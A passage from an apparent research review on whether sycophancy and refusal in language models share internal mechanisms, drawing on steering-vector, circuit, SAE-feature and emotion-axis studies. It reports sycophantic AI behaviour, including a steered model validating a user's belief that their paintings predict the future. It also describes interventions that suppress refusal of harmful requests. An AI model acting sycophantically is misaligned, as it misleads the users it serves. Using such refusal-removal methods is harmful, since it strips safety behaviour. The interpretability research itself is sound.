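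Their full protocol held out whole questions, shuffled the labels within each question to measure chance performance, and set a minimum AUROC of 0.70 in advance. Neither model reached that minimum. Qwen scored 0.582, just above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.574, and Llama scored 0.548, below its threshold of 0.581. As a positive control, the same method perfectly distinguished prompts with pushback from prompts without it. This control is easy because pushback also changes a prompt's length and format, so it doesn't show that the method would find a subtle direction.

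Because both directions failed, the researchers did not try steering with them. The result applies to single linear directions at one token in very small models. It also pools four kinds of pressure, which may affect models differently. Qwen switched more often under simple doubt than under the emotional appeal (50% and 38%), while Llama did the opposite (38% and 52%). If models process different kinds of pressure with different attention heads, as Chen and colleagues found for doubt and stated opinions, a single direction may not predict switching under all of them.

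### Borrowing a skeptic's vector

If a sycophancy vector isolated one special direction, unrelated vectors should work much less well. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tested this with vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, built by subtracting the model's default activations from its activations while playing the role. The researchers built these vectors without sycophancy data but used such data to choose the steering strength.

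The models chose between two answers to philosophical questions after the user had stated an opinion. On average, steering with the vectors for the three roles reduced the log-odds of the user's preferred answer by 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and by 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. The cosine similarity between every role vector and the purpose-built vector was below 0.17 in absolute value.

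The percentages depend on the measure. The roles lowered the rate at which Qwen chose the user's answer by an average of 13.0 percentage points, about 62% of the 20.9-point drop from the purpose-built vector. On Gemma, the roles lowered the rate by 9.2 points, slightly more than the purpose-built vector's 8.9. Ten random vectors of the same length as the purpose-built vector also lowered Qwen's log-odds, by 1.10 on average (standard deviation 0.83), compared with 1.97 for the purpose-built vector. Part of the 98% may therefore reflect Qwen's sensitivity to any disturbance rather than doubt or scrutiny.

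Even so, the Gemma result suggests that several nearly perpendicular directions can reduce sycophancy, much as several can induce refusal. A low cosine between refusal and one sycophancy vector would then be weak evidence that the others also have a low cosine with refusal. The vectors also don't always have the effects their role names suggest. On Qwen, steering away from a Contrarian role reduced sycophancy.

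Philosophical questions have no agreed answers, so this benchmark can't distinguish a contrary model from an independent one. The researchers therefore gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. Qwen stated the correct fact in all 16 cases with either the Skeptic or the Judge vector, as it did without steering. This suggests that the vectors leave factual knowledge intact, but it is weaker evidence that they don't make Qwen contrary, because the grader, an AI model, checked whether the correct fact appeared and not whether Qwen agreed with the user. A response that disagreed with a true claim and then restated it could have passed.

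### Why some steering looks selective

By contrast, Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer sycophantic agreement with little effect on genuine agreement. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| Experiment | Groups compared | Where researchers read activations | Where they steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides of a topic | Disagreement and agreement, on opinions and facts | Last prompt token | Residual stream, layer 8 |
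| Capitulation | Switching and holding firm, on trivia | Last prompt token | Nowhere |
| Attention heads | Backing down and holding firm, on misconceptions | Apparently the second reply | Heads, mostly in middle layers |
| Role vectors | Playing a role and default behaviour | Role-played responses | Residual stream, middle layer |
| Selective steering | Sycophantic agreement and all other cases, on known facts | End of the response | Residual stream, selectively from about layer 20 in Qwen3-30B |

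The results most likely differ because the vectors were built by comparing different groups. In the earlier hypothetical model, which had one feature for agreement and another for correctness, the two parts of the sycophantic agreement direction roughly cancelled on true claims. A vector built like Buchan's captures mainly the agreement feature, so nothing cancels and agreement falls for both true and false claims. The same two features could therefore produce both results.

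The choice of layer may also matter, since Buchan steered at early layers and the two kinds of agreement separate only in later ones. However, his vector also affected true claims at layer 16, and it did almost nothing at layer 24. The choice of model is a less likely explanation, since steering was also selective in LLaMA-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model Buchan used.

The tests also differed. On the controlled datasets, sycophantic agreement started near zero, so Vennemeyer and colleagues could only increase it. On TruthfulQA they could reduce it, but only 6.2% of responses initially showed genuine agreement, so that rate could fall by at most 6.2 percentage points. Relative to their starting rates, sycophantic agreement fell by 9% and genuine agreement by 3%, a much smaller gap than the drops in percentage points suggest.

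Building both kinds of vector in one model and testing them on Buchan's paired statements would show which difference matters.

### Controls for a comparison with refusal

A study that steers sycophancy and then measures refusal should include true claims that the model accepts without steering. Some should be phrased so that the model agrees by answering "no", as when a user asks "Am I wrong to think the Earth is round?" A vector that only favours the word "no" would increase agreement on these questions, while one that makes the model contrary would reduce it. The study also needs cases in which the user rightly corrects the model, because a stubborn model would still accept the true claims.

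To interpret any change in refusal, researchers need to test harmless requests too. Buchan suggests that his vector may reduce agreement with facts by partly activating refusal, which he calls refusal leakage, but he did not test this. A request for a packing list contains no claim to dispute, so if steering against sycophancy made the model refuse it, the vector would be affecting refusal or damaging the model in general, not just making it disagree with claims. If refusals increased only for harmful requests, a link between refusal and sycophancy would be more plausible.

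Adding several random vectors of the same length at the same layers and tokens would show how much of each change comes from simply disturbing the model. One random vector is not enough when the effects of random vectors vary as much as they did on Qwen 3 32B.

Finally, researchers should use separate sets of questions to build the vectors, choose the steering strength and measure the effects, keeping every version of a question in the same set. They should also grade the model's final answer. Aamir and Bin Adil found that searching replies for the correct answer missed 18 to 24 percentage points of capitulation, because a reply like "it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer, Mars, even though it rejects it.

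## Do the two behaviours use the same layers, features and circuits?

Cosine similarity and steering don't show which parts of the model write a direction and which read it, so researchers have to look for those parts to find a shared mechanism. If a model estimated approval in its early layers and used the estimate for both behaviours, refusal and sycophancy should share some early components, and disabling those components should change both.

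Researchers have looked for both behaviours inside a single model at least twice, once by tracing circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and once by comparing SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuit study didn't count shared connections. The feature comparison found no shared features, but it had few opportunities to find any.

### Splitting a circuit at the steering vector

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, wanted to know whether steering acts through the computation that the unmodified model uses. They took a direction at one layer and the dot product of the activation with it, which they call its coordinate. They then looked for two circuits:

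- A reconstruction circuit lies before that layer and contains the connections that rebuild the coordinate after the researchers have corrupted it.
- A transmission circuit lies after that layer and contains the connections that carry a steering intervention into the words the model writes.

The connections are called edges. Each edge is the contribution that one attention or MLP output makes to the input of a later component. The researchers estimated each edge's effect from gradients at five points between a clean run and a corrupted one, then tested sets of high-scoring edges directly. They scored each set in two ways:

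faithfulness = (circuit only − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

necessity = (clean − circuit corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the coordinate is 10 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. If keeping only the circuit's edges clean gives 9, faithfulness is 90%. If corrupting only those edges gives 2, necessity is 80%. The researchers called a circuit faithful if its faithfulness reached 85%.

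They also distinguished connected circuits from lists of the highest-scoring edges. Every edge in a connected circuit lies on a complete path from the starting point to the target, whereas a list can include edges just before the target without any of the edges that feed them.

### A narrow route to refusal

The refusal direction was the direction between harmful and harmless prompts at layer 15. The clean run used a harmful prompt, and the corrupted run used the same prompt with the refusal direction removed at every layer. A connected circuit of 699 of the 260,956 candidate edges reproduced the coordinate with 98.84% faithfulness and had 93.90% necessity.

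To test whether the edges affect refusal through the layer-15 coordinate or through something else they write, the researchers corrupted a separate set, the 3,000 highest-scoring edges. The model then refused 20.3% of 64 harmful prompts, down from 93.8%. The log-odds of a refusal at the end of the prompt fell from 4.943 to −9.734, while corrupting matched random sets barely changed the log-odds. When the researchers restored only the coordinate, the log-odds rose to 4.099, recovering 94.2% of the loss.

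That is a large effect for a single coordinate, but the method of corruption made a large effect more likely. The corrupted activations came from a run with the refusal direction removed, so much of the damage was along the coordinate that the researchers later restored. The log-odds also measure only how a reply is likely to begin. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu therefore don't claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

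They found the transmission circuit by steering against refusal at every token, including generated ones, which lowered the refusal rate from 98.44% to 3.13%. When steering could act only through 8,000 later edges, the rate fell to 9.38%. Blocking those edges cancelled the effect entirely. A random circuit of the same size transmitted no detectable effect.

Dividing the circuit search at the refusal direction also worked better than searching from input to output in one step. The researchers joined the 699 early edges to 10,000 later ones and compared this circuit with an equally large one from the one-step search. Keeping only the joined circuit clean preserved refusal on 90.63% of prompts, compared with 51.56% for the one-step circuit. However, the joined circuit passed on the whole layer-15 activation, so this doesn't show that the coordinate along the refusal direction is enough on its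 own to preserve refusal.

### A broader route to sycophancy

For sycophancy, each question came with an instruction either to be sycophantic or not to be. The researchers built one direction from the end of the prompt at layer 15 and another, a persona vector, from the average over the response at layer 20. On 300 questions, steering with the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap in sycophancy between the two instructions. Steering with the persona vector closed 21.0%, and steering with both closed 74.9%.

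Steering with the response direction acted through a small circuit, as it had for refusal. Full steering lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100, and steering through only 2,998 edges lowered it to 39.4.

Rebuilding the coordinates took far more edges than refusal did. A connected circuit for the prompt coordinate passed the 85% faithfulness threshold only at 16,451 edges. The largest connected circuit tested for the response coordinate had 14,656 edges and reached 77.1%. The threshold somewhat exaggerates the contrast with refusal, because a prompt circuit with 3,403 edges reached 82.0% faithfulness. But that circuit's necessity was only 59.5%, so the model could still build much of the coordinate without those edges.

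The researchers then measured how much of the instruction's natural effect depended on the response coordinate. They stored a sycophantic answer and a normal answer to each question, and measured how much the instruction changed the model's preference between them. At each token of the answer, they replaced parts of the layer-20 activation from the sycophantic run with the corresponding parts from the other run:

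- Replacing only the response coordinate removed 29.73% of the effect.
- Replacing everything except that coordinate removed 48.51%.
- Replacing the whole activation removed 80.80%.

Even the full replacement left about a fifth of the effect, probably because later layers could still use the sycophantic instruction in the prompt. The single coordinate accounted for nearly a third of the effect, so the response direction matters, but most of the effect lies outside it.

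Tests on individual edges led to the same conclusion. Corrupting just 50 edges chosen from the natural contrast lowered the sycophancy score from 80.19 to 45.87, while corrupting a matched random set lowered it to 72.02. Those 50 edges reproduced only 8.7% of the difference in the response coordinate. A complete circuit from instruction to output needed 99,979 edges to preserve most of the sycophancy.

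This breadth may be partly due to how sycophancy was defined. The automated grader gave a single score for excessive agreement, praise and validation, but Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreement and praise have separate directions, so one averaged direction would miss part of the behaviour. The model may also have flattered only because it was instructed to. The circuit for this kind of sycophancy could therefore include components for general compliance that play no part in unrequested praise.

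### Small circuits can still overlap with large ones

These results don't show whether refusal and sycophancy have separate mechanisms. Refusal has a compact reconstruction circuit and sycophancy doesn't, but the size of two circuits doesn't determine how much they overlap. The 16,451-edge sycophancy circuit could contain all 699 edges of the refusal circuit or none of them. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a count of shared edges.

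Such a count would be easy to make, because both circuits come from the same 260,956 candidates and end at layer 15. By chance alone, they would share about 44 edges:

699 × 16,451 / 260,956 ≈ 44

A third circuit, for an unrelated trait, would provide a better baseline than chance.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also warn that edge counts aren't directly comparable when the targets or the boundaries of the circuits differ. The experiments differed in several such ways:

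| | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural contrast | Harmful and harmless prompts | Instructions for and against sycophancy |
| Corruption for reconstruction | Remove the direction at every layer | Replace the selected coordinate with its value from the other instruction |
| Connected reconstruction circuit | 699 edges (0.27% of candidates) | Prompt: 16,451 edges (6.30%). Response: none reached 85% |
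| Transmission circuit | 8,000 edges from layer 15 (4.12%) | 2,998 edges from layer 20 (4.27%) |
| Role of the coordinate | Restores 94.2% of artificial damage | Accounts for 29.73% of an instruction's effect |

The last row is the easiest to misread because its two figures measure different things. The refusal figure is the share of artificial damage that the coordinate repaired, while the sycophancy figure is the share of a natural difference that disappeared when the researchers replaced the coordinate. To match the sycophancy test, a refusal test would swap only the refusal coordinate between a request the model refuses and a similar one it answers, then measure how much of the difference disappeared. The result could be well below 94.2%.

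### How researchers can detect sharing

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, counted the components shared by sycophancy and lying, rather than by sycophancy and refusal. The study covered twelve open-weight models from five laboratories. In the sycophancy prompts, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In the main lying task, the model judges whether a statement is true or false.

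Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output changed between true and false claims. He did this separately for the two tasks, using different trivia questions, and counted how many of the top K heads appeared in both rankings. In a model with N heads, about K²/N would match by chance. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so two lists of 15 would share about one by chance, but they shared 13. Across the twelve models, the lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%.

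Sentiment and topic tasks produced 4 to 7 times as many matches as chance, so a model reuses some heads even for unrelated tasks. Tasks that involved judging correctness produced 12 to 25 times as many as chance. Pandey also traced individual connections, or edges, in Gemma-2-2B. The effects of 275 edges on sycophancy correlated at 0.993 with their effects on factual judgement.

However, the tasks may share error detection rather than deception or sycophancy. The sycophancy contrast compares users who are wrong with users who are right, not answers that defer with answers that don't, so both contrast sets vary the truth of a claim in the prompt. The overlap is good evidence that models check a user's claim with many of the heads they use to check any other claim, but it doesn't identify what makes them agree when the user is wrong.

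Two further results fit this interpretation. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy hardly changed (69% to 70%). The heads therefore seem to help keep the model from agreeing with false claims, but don't seem to be needed for factual accuracy. When Meta updated the post-training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama model, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but 51 of the top 72 heads were still shared, down from 57.

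The effect of switching off the heads varied between models. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points. The number of matching heads also depended on how Pandey ranked them. In Llama-3.1-8B, 21 of the top 32 heads matched when he ranked them by changes in their output, but only 3 of the top 15 matched when he ranked them by patching each head and measuring the effect on the answer. The second result is still more than chance, but it is a much smaller share.

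Many of the same heads were also important when a model responded to opinions such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", but they wrote in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness (absolute cosine below 0.14). The same heads can therefore carry different information for different tasks, so a high overlap in heads doesn't by itself show that two behaviours share a representation.

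Pandey did not test refusal, but the same method would work for it. Researchers could rank heads separately for refusal and sycophancy in one model, include a control task, and switch off the shared heads to see whether both behaviours change. The refusal contrast would need to hold harmfulness fixed. Otherwise, researchers might find heads that evaluate requests and claims in general, much as Pandey seems to have found heads that detect errors.

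### Different layers and no shared features

An informal test in 2026 compared refusal and sycophancy directly, using SAE features from layers 7 to 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For refusal, it contrasted harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly with high confidence, with an added sentence saying three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer.

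The researcher computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour in every layer and kept the SAE features that aligned closely with it. He then used integrated gradients, a method that adds up a feature's estimated effect between two inputs, to select features that influenced the model's output. The strongest refusal feature was at layer 11 and the strongest sycophancy feature was at layer 18. No feature was on both behaviours' lists in any reported layer.

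The lists were very short, though. Two lists can share at most as many features as the shorter one contains:

| Layer | Refusal features | Sycophancy features | Most that could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 13, 15, 17, 18, 20 and 25 | 0 in each | 0 to 6 | 0 |

At most nine matches were possible in the reported layers. Raising the limit from ten to 20 features per layer couldn't change the result, because no list in the table had more than nine. The selection method also made matches less likely, since a feature had to align closely with both directions to appear on both lists. Few features could align with both if the directions were nearly perpendicular.

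Pandey's results show how much list length can matter. At layer 19 of the same model, sycophancy and lying shared 41 of their top 100 SAE features but only two of their top ten. Sycophancy and sentiment classification shared 24 of their top 100. Pandey ranked features differently, so these figures aren't a direct baseline. Still, a comparison of refusal and sycophancy would be more convincing if it used longer lists and included a pair of behaviours known to share features.

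The difference in depth is also hard to interpret. The sycophancy task required the model to choose an answer letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues traced that choice to layer 17 onward, but could detect the influence of a user's opinion from around layer 12, so a peak at layer 18 may show where the model selects its answer rather than where social pressure first affects it. The separation in depth also may not apply to other models or tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used tests to select a layer for each direction, and chose layer 15 for both the refusal direction and the sycophancy prompt direction.

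The Llama test counted yielding to three other AIs as sycophancy. No user stated a view or could be pleased by the answer, so the test has little bearing on user approval. A model might change its answer because it treats agreement among other systems as evidence, as in the in-context updating that Shapira and colleagues describe. The prompts for the two behaviours also differed in subject, format and type of answer. Any of these differences could lead to separate features even if a model used one mechanism for refusing users and agreeing with them.

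The labels on the features are uncertain too. The leading refusal feature had an activation of 23.75 on a request about identity theft but at most 2.98 on harmless prompts, including ones with similar vocabulary. The feature may detect harm rather than the decision to refuse, a distinction Zhao and colleagues make. The leading sycophancy feature had an average activation of 1.02 at the final token under pressure and 0.096 without pressure, but it also responded to mathematical and logical notation.

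Finally, the SAE was trained on the base version of Llama, before chat training. A base-model SAE can still find refusal features. The test recovered four that earlier work had identified, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also used a base-model SAE to find a feature that promotes an opening word of refusals. But chat training could create or change representations that a base-model SAE captures poorly, so failing to find a shared feature is weaker evidence than finding one.

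### Taking the steering vectors apart

Researchers can also approximate a steering vector as a weighted sum of a few SAE feature directions. If the same feature had a substantial weight in both the refusal and sycophancy vectors from one layer, it would be a good candidate for a shared representation.

Researchers applied this method to both behaviours in Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. They took a refusal vector from the difference between the original model and a copy edited to stop it refusing. Two features at layer 16 were enough to reproduce the vector's effect. Removing their combined direction suppressed refusal at least as well as removing the original vector, without lowering performance on MMLU. One of the features responded to obscene content and the other mostly to apologies. The researchers caution that they obtained the vector in a single, unusual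 way and tested the result on only 100 examples.

The sycophancy vector was harder to approximate. It was built at layer 20 from multiple-choice answers, following Panickssery and colleagues, and approximated with three features. One responded to answers, some of them incorrect. Another seemed to respond to repeated phrases, and the third became active after a multiple-choice answer. None was clearly about pleasing a user.

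Steering with the three-feature version was also less effective. For example, when asked whether everyone should eat candy at every meal, the model first said it agreed, then said it was a bad idea. In two Gemma models, the researchers couldn't find any small set of features that reproduced the effects of sycophancy steering.

This resembles the circuit results in Qwen, where a narrow description worked better for refusal than for sycophancy. But the vectors came from different layers with separate SAEs, so their features can't be matched by number, and the experiment doesn't measure overlap. The sycophancy features may also reflect the multiple-choice format more than the behaviour. One of them identified correct MMLU answers 56.1% of the time, although the features did much worse on TruthfulQA.

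Whether the two behaviours appear to share components also depends on the size of the units compared. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) grouped the SAE features of Gemma2-2B into 270 "parcels" with similar activity across tasks. Failures to refuse and sycophantic answers both involved larger changes in parcels related to controlling behaviour than in those related to representing facts. For failures to refuse, the changes included lower activity in a parcel for legal and moral evaluation and higher activity in one for processing concrete actions. The behaviours look related at this coarse level, but that is only a reason to look for shared components, because two failures can both affect "behavioural control" without involving the same parcel, much less the same feature.

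### Changing a feature and measuring both behaviours

Changing a feature and measuring both behaviours is a more direct test than counting matches. Wang and colleagues did this in their training experiment, with one sycophancy feature in each of three Qwen3.5 models. They first confirmed that the feature could affect sycophancy. In the smallest model, adding it to the activations made 87.7% of initially independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it made 57.4% of initially sycophantic answers independent.

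As described earlier, adding the feature during fine-tuning left the models less sycophantic but didn't consistently increase direct refusals. When Wang and colleagues instead subtracted the feature during fine-tuning, all three models ended up substantially more sycophantic than they did after ordinary fine-tuning. If the feature were part of a shared mechanism for pleasing users, refusals should have fallen. They fell modestly in the smallest model, stayed the same in the middle one and rose slightly in the largest.

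This is better evidence for separation than the absence of matching features, because sycophancy changed in both directions while direct refusal didn't consistently change with it. But it covers only one feature per model, and training can change much more than the feature researchers add or subtract. Refusal also partly recovered under social pressure, so the two behaviours may still be connected in a way that matters only when a request includes a reason to please the user.

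## Does a broader emotional or social representation drive both?

A broad property such as emotional tone may affect many computations at once, so it could influence both refusal and sycophancy even if they share few components. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, in which Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B using emotional text, without any refusals or sycophantic answers. Adding this direction makes the model refuse less and agree with users' opinions more often.

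### Building the two axes

Psychologists often place emotions on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Joy and relief are both pleasant, but joy has higher arousal.

Sun and colleagues used about 211,000 text samples labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion they computed a difference-in-means vector, with the neutral samples as the comparison group. They also asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, from −1 to 1. Some of Llama's ratings were:

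| Emotion | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Excitement | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Relief | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Anger | −0.67 | 0.87 |
| Sadness | −0.80 | −0.60 |

To connect the vectors to the ratings, they subtracted the average of all 27 vectors from each one and found the principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors differ most. If zᵢ is a vector's position along component i, they fitted weights βᵢ so that

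predicted arousal = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₖzₖ

The arousal axis is the sum of the component directions with the same weights. The valence axis was built the same way, and the two axes were then made perpendicular.

The predictions correlated with the model's own ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but a close fit is easier to get with only 27 words. In a harder test against human ratings of 44,728 words, positions along the valence axis correlated at 0.71 and positions along the arousal axis at only 0.23. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on context, which isolated words lack. Even so, the arousal axis, which has the clearest effects on refusal and sycophancy, has the weaker link to human ratings.

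### What happened to refusal and sycophancy

They then steered Llama along each axis. HarmBench contains harmful requests, while OKTest and XSTest mainly test whether a model refuses safe ones. The three sycophancy benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy and language research. The score is how often the model picks the answer that matches the user's stated opinion.

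| Benchmark | No steering | Lower arousal | Higher arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal: HarmBench | 86.5% | 93.5% (−0.30) | 59.5% (+0.30) |
| Refusal: OKTest | 20% | 86% (−0.45) | — |
| Refusal: XSTest | 8% | 86% (−0.45) | — |
| Sycophancy: Political Typology | 78% | 61% (−0.30) | 84% (+0.30) |
| Sycophancy: NLP Survey | 97% | 84% (−0.30) | — |
| Sycophancy: PhilPapers | 69% | 65% (−0.30) | 71% (+0.25) |

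The numbers in brackets are steering strengths. Nine random directions had almost no effect on either behaviour.

The largest refusal effects are the least reliable. At a strength of 0.45, arousal steering produced broken text in 29% to 71% of outputs. If the 86% figures include every output, the classifier must have counted some broken text as refusals. At 0.20 or below, fewer than 2% of outputs were broken, but the effects were much smaller. At 0.10, refusal on HarmBench rose only to 90.0% or fell only to 82.5%.

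Valence had less consistent effects. Lowering it to −0.30 raised refusal on XSTest from 8% to 55% and cut sycophancy on Political Typology from 78% to 47%, a bigger drop than arousal steering produced. On NLP Survey, however, sycophancy fell in both directions, to 85% with raised valence and to 91% with lowered valence.

The arousal axis also affected refusal in two Qwen3 models, although the steering had to be about seven times as strong. In Qwen3-14B, HarmBench refusal ranged from 95.5% to 67.0%, and only 0.5% of outputs were broken at either extreme. The study gives no sycophancy figures for the Qwen3 models, so the evidence that one axis affects both behaviours comes only from Llama.

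Refusal and sycophancy moved in opposite directions along this axis, which fits general compliance or an estimate of the user's approval better than an estimate of an evaluator's approval.

### Is the axis about emotion?

The effects on text give some reason to doubt that a broader emotional or social representation drives both refusal and sycophancy. Lowering arousal as far as possible had a large effect on refusal but reduced the arousal of ordinary generated text by only 0.16 on a five-point scale. Raising valence increased the text's arousal by 0.49, about as much as raising arousal did (0.50). If emotional intensity made the model agree with users, raising valence should have increased sycophancy, but it reduced sycophancy on NLP Survey.

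Steering with single emotions creates a similar problem. By Llama's own ratings, joy and excitement are pleasant and high-arousal, so adding them should reduce refusal. Instead, adding the joy vector raised refusal on HarmBench from 86.5% to 95.5%, and adding the excitement vector raised it to 93.8%. Sadness is unpleasant and calm, so subtracting it should increase sycophancy, but it reduced sycophancy on Political Typology from 78.2% to 61.4%.

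These results could be due to the shared comparison group, which gives all the emotion vectors a common part. Sun and colleagues subtracted the average vector to build their axes, which removed this common part, but it remains in the single-emotion vectors. Either way, we can't predict an emotion's effect from its valence and arousal alone.

They also argue that their axes control sycophancy better than single emotions do, and they name disgust as the strongest single emotion, with a reduction of 11 points. But their table shows that fear reduced sycophancy more, to 57.2%, which is slightly lower than the 60.6% they got with arousal.

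### Is it about word choice?

Sun and colleagues propose an explanation they call lexical mediation. Refusals tend to use a few characteristic words. "I can't", for instance, appeared in 77.1% of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant answers. When the model converts its final activation into word probabilities, words typical of refusal correspond to slightly lower valence and arousal than "Here" or "Yes". Raising arousal would therefore make "Here" more likely, and an answer that starts with "Here" will probably go on to help.

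Steering did change the first word. At +0.30, a refusal word was the most likely start for 68% of harmful prompts, down from 91%, and the refusal rate fell by about as much. But anything that makes a model less likely to refuse will also change how its answers begin.

They looked for a cause in the neurons of the MLP layers, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when active. The 50 neurons that most strongly promoted refusal words pointed towards lower arousal, while those that promoted compliance words were near zero or pointed towards higher arousal. This is partly a result of how they chose the neurons, because if refusal words correspond to low arousal, neurons that promote those words will tend to point that way too. Switching off the 50 refusal neurons reduced refusal by about 2%, and switching off 500 reduced it by about 5%. Switching off random neurons changed it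 by at most 0.5%. The selected neurons therefore contribute to refusal, but most of it doesn't depend on them.

In a further experiment, fixing the scores of 21 characteristic words at their values from the start of the answer had a much larger effect, reducing refusal from 86.5% to 26.0%. Fixing 21 random words had no effect. However, most refusals begin with "I", so fixing its score makes it very likely after every later word, which could garble the answer until it no longer counts as a refusal. The random words don't control for this because they seldom have high scores at the start.

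Fixing the scores also didn't remove the effect of steering. With the scores fixed, lowering arousal by 0.10 raised refusal from 26.0% to 44.0%, compared with a rise from 86.5% to 90.0% when they weren't fixed. Steering may already have changed the scores before the researchers fixed them, so this doesn't rule out an effect through word choice.

Word choice is a weaker explanation for sycophancy. On the multiple-choice questions, the answer that matches the user's opinion presumably varies between questions, so making "Here" or "Yes" more likely wouldn't consistently favour it. Sun and colleagues tested their explanation only on refusal.

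A general tendency to comply is a simpler explanation for both effects, and the paper describes higher arousal as increasing compliant behaviour. But that tendency should also raise scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. Llama scored 62.7% without steering, 60.9% with arousal raised by 0.20 and 61.2% with it lowered by 0.20. This is only weak evidence against general compliance, because the score may depend more on ability than willingness. The sycophancy questions had no correct answers and no opportunity for unrequested praise, so they can't show whether the axis affects deference to false claims or a wish to please.

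### Positive emotion without approval-seeking

Results from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, suggest that valence affects sycophancy more than arousal does. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), researchers built vectors for 171 emotion concepts from short stories about characters experiencing each emotion. Adding the vectors for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it less sycophantic but also harsher.

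For example, a user wrote that their paintings predict the future. Without steering, Claude explained how coincidences can seem meaningful. With the "loving" vector added, it told the user to paint hopeful scenes "instead of fearing your gift".

The effect of "calm" is hard to reconcile with the result in Llama, where lower arousal reduced sycophancy. Calm is also pleasant, though, and its pleasantness may have had a larger effect than its low arousal. The tests also differed. Claude wrote full replies to implausible claims, while Llama chose between opinions.

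Sofroniew and colleagues also found the "angry" vector active when Claude refused harmful requests, including a request to keep vulnerable players gambling. They found these cases by looking at text where the vector was most active, so they don't show how often the vector is active during refusals or whether it contributes to them. Llama rates anger as a high-arousal emotion, yet higher arousal made Llama refuse less.

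Even if these vectors represent emotion concepts, they may not work as emotions do in people. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the vectors change Claude's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as biological emotions do.

Positive emotion might increase sycophancy because it overlaps with a desire for approval. A 2026 experiment on Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B tried to separate the two. The researchers built one direction from stories about happy, loving and proud characters, and another from stories about characters who seek approval or validation or please people. They removed from each direction the part that lies along the other, then steered the models with what remained.

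Steering with the full approval-seeking direction raised sycophancy from about 20% to 80% in Qwen and 17% to 62% in Gemma. Removing the positive-emotion part of that direction stopped it from raising sycophancy in either model. The positive-emotion direction still raised sycophancy after its approval-seeking part was removed.

The researchers concluded that approval-seeking doesn't drive sycophancy, and reported that the remaining approval-seeking direction lowers it. In Qwen, sycophancy fell only from about 20% to 18%, or roughly two of the 100 prompts, which is more safely described as little or no effect.

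This is evidence against approval-seeking as a separate driver, but the part that the two directions have in common could still include an expectation of being liked, since people in stories who feel loved or proud have often just won someone's approval. The directions also represent characters' desire for approval, which may differ from a model's own estimate of whether the user will approve. The prompts contained dubious claims and ideas but no harmful requests, so the experiment didn't test whether either direction affects refusal of such requests.

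### Warmth, flattery and conflict avoidance

*Gotta Catch them all* separates approval-seeking from other motives more directly. It instructed Gemma-2-9B to play three characters: someone warm who wants harmony, someone who flatters to win approval, and someone anxious who gives in to avoid conflict. A fourth character was honest and balanced. The model played each character in the same 948 situations involving social pressure to agree.

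In one situation, a doctor praises Sarah for looking after her health, but Sarah has unspoken concerns about her treatment. All three sycophantic characters accepted the praise and kept quiet about the concerns. The balanced character thanked the doctor and then asked about the treatment.

A probe distinguished the characters perfectly from layer 14 onward, but their replies were harder to tell apart. An AI judge that read only the text and chose among five sets of instructions, including one against sycophancy, was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised flattery in 72.0% of cases but conflict avoidance in only 18.7%.

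The probe's perfect accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers read the activations at the end of a prompt that already described the character, and the probe could rely on that description. They therefore wrote other situations meant to evoke each motive without describing a character. A probe separated these with 96.7% accuracy, but the situations for different motives could still differ in wording. The most useful test used the same probe on both kinds of prompt, and accuracy reached 81.7% at layer 22 after the researchers corrected for a constant difference between the two kinds.

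They also found that the balanced character's activations were closest to the conflict-avoidant character's in 84.7% of situations, but its replies most often resembled the flatterer's (54.2%). They conclude that training may have made the model more conflict-avoidant than approval-seeking by default.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The balanced character's activations formed a separate group from those of all three sycophantic characters, and even the nearest neighbour can still be far away. The differences in text were also small, with average similarities to the balanced character of 0.648 for flattery, 0.627 for warmth and 0.609 for conflict avoidance. The balanced character is also a role the model was told to play, so it may not represent the model's default.

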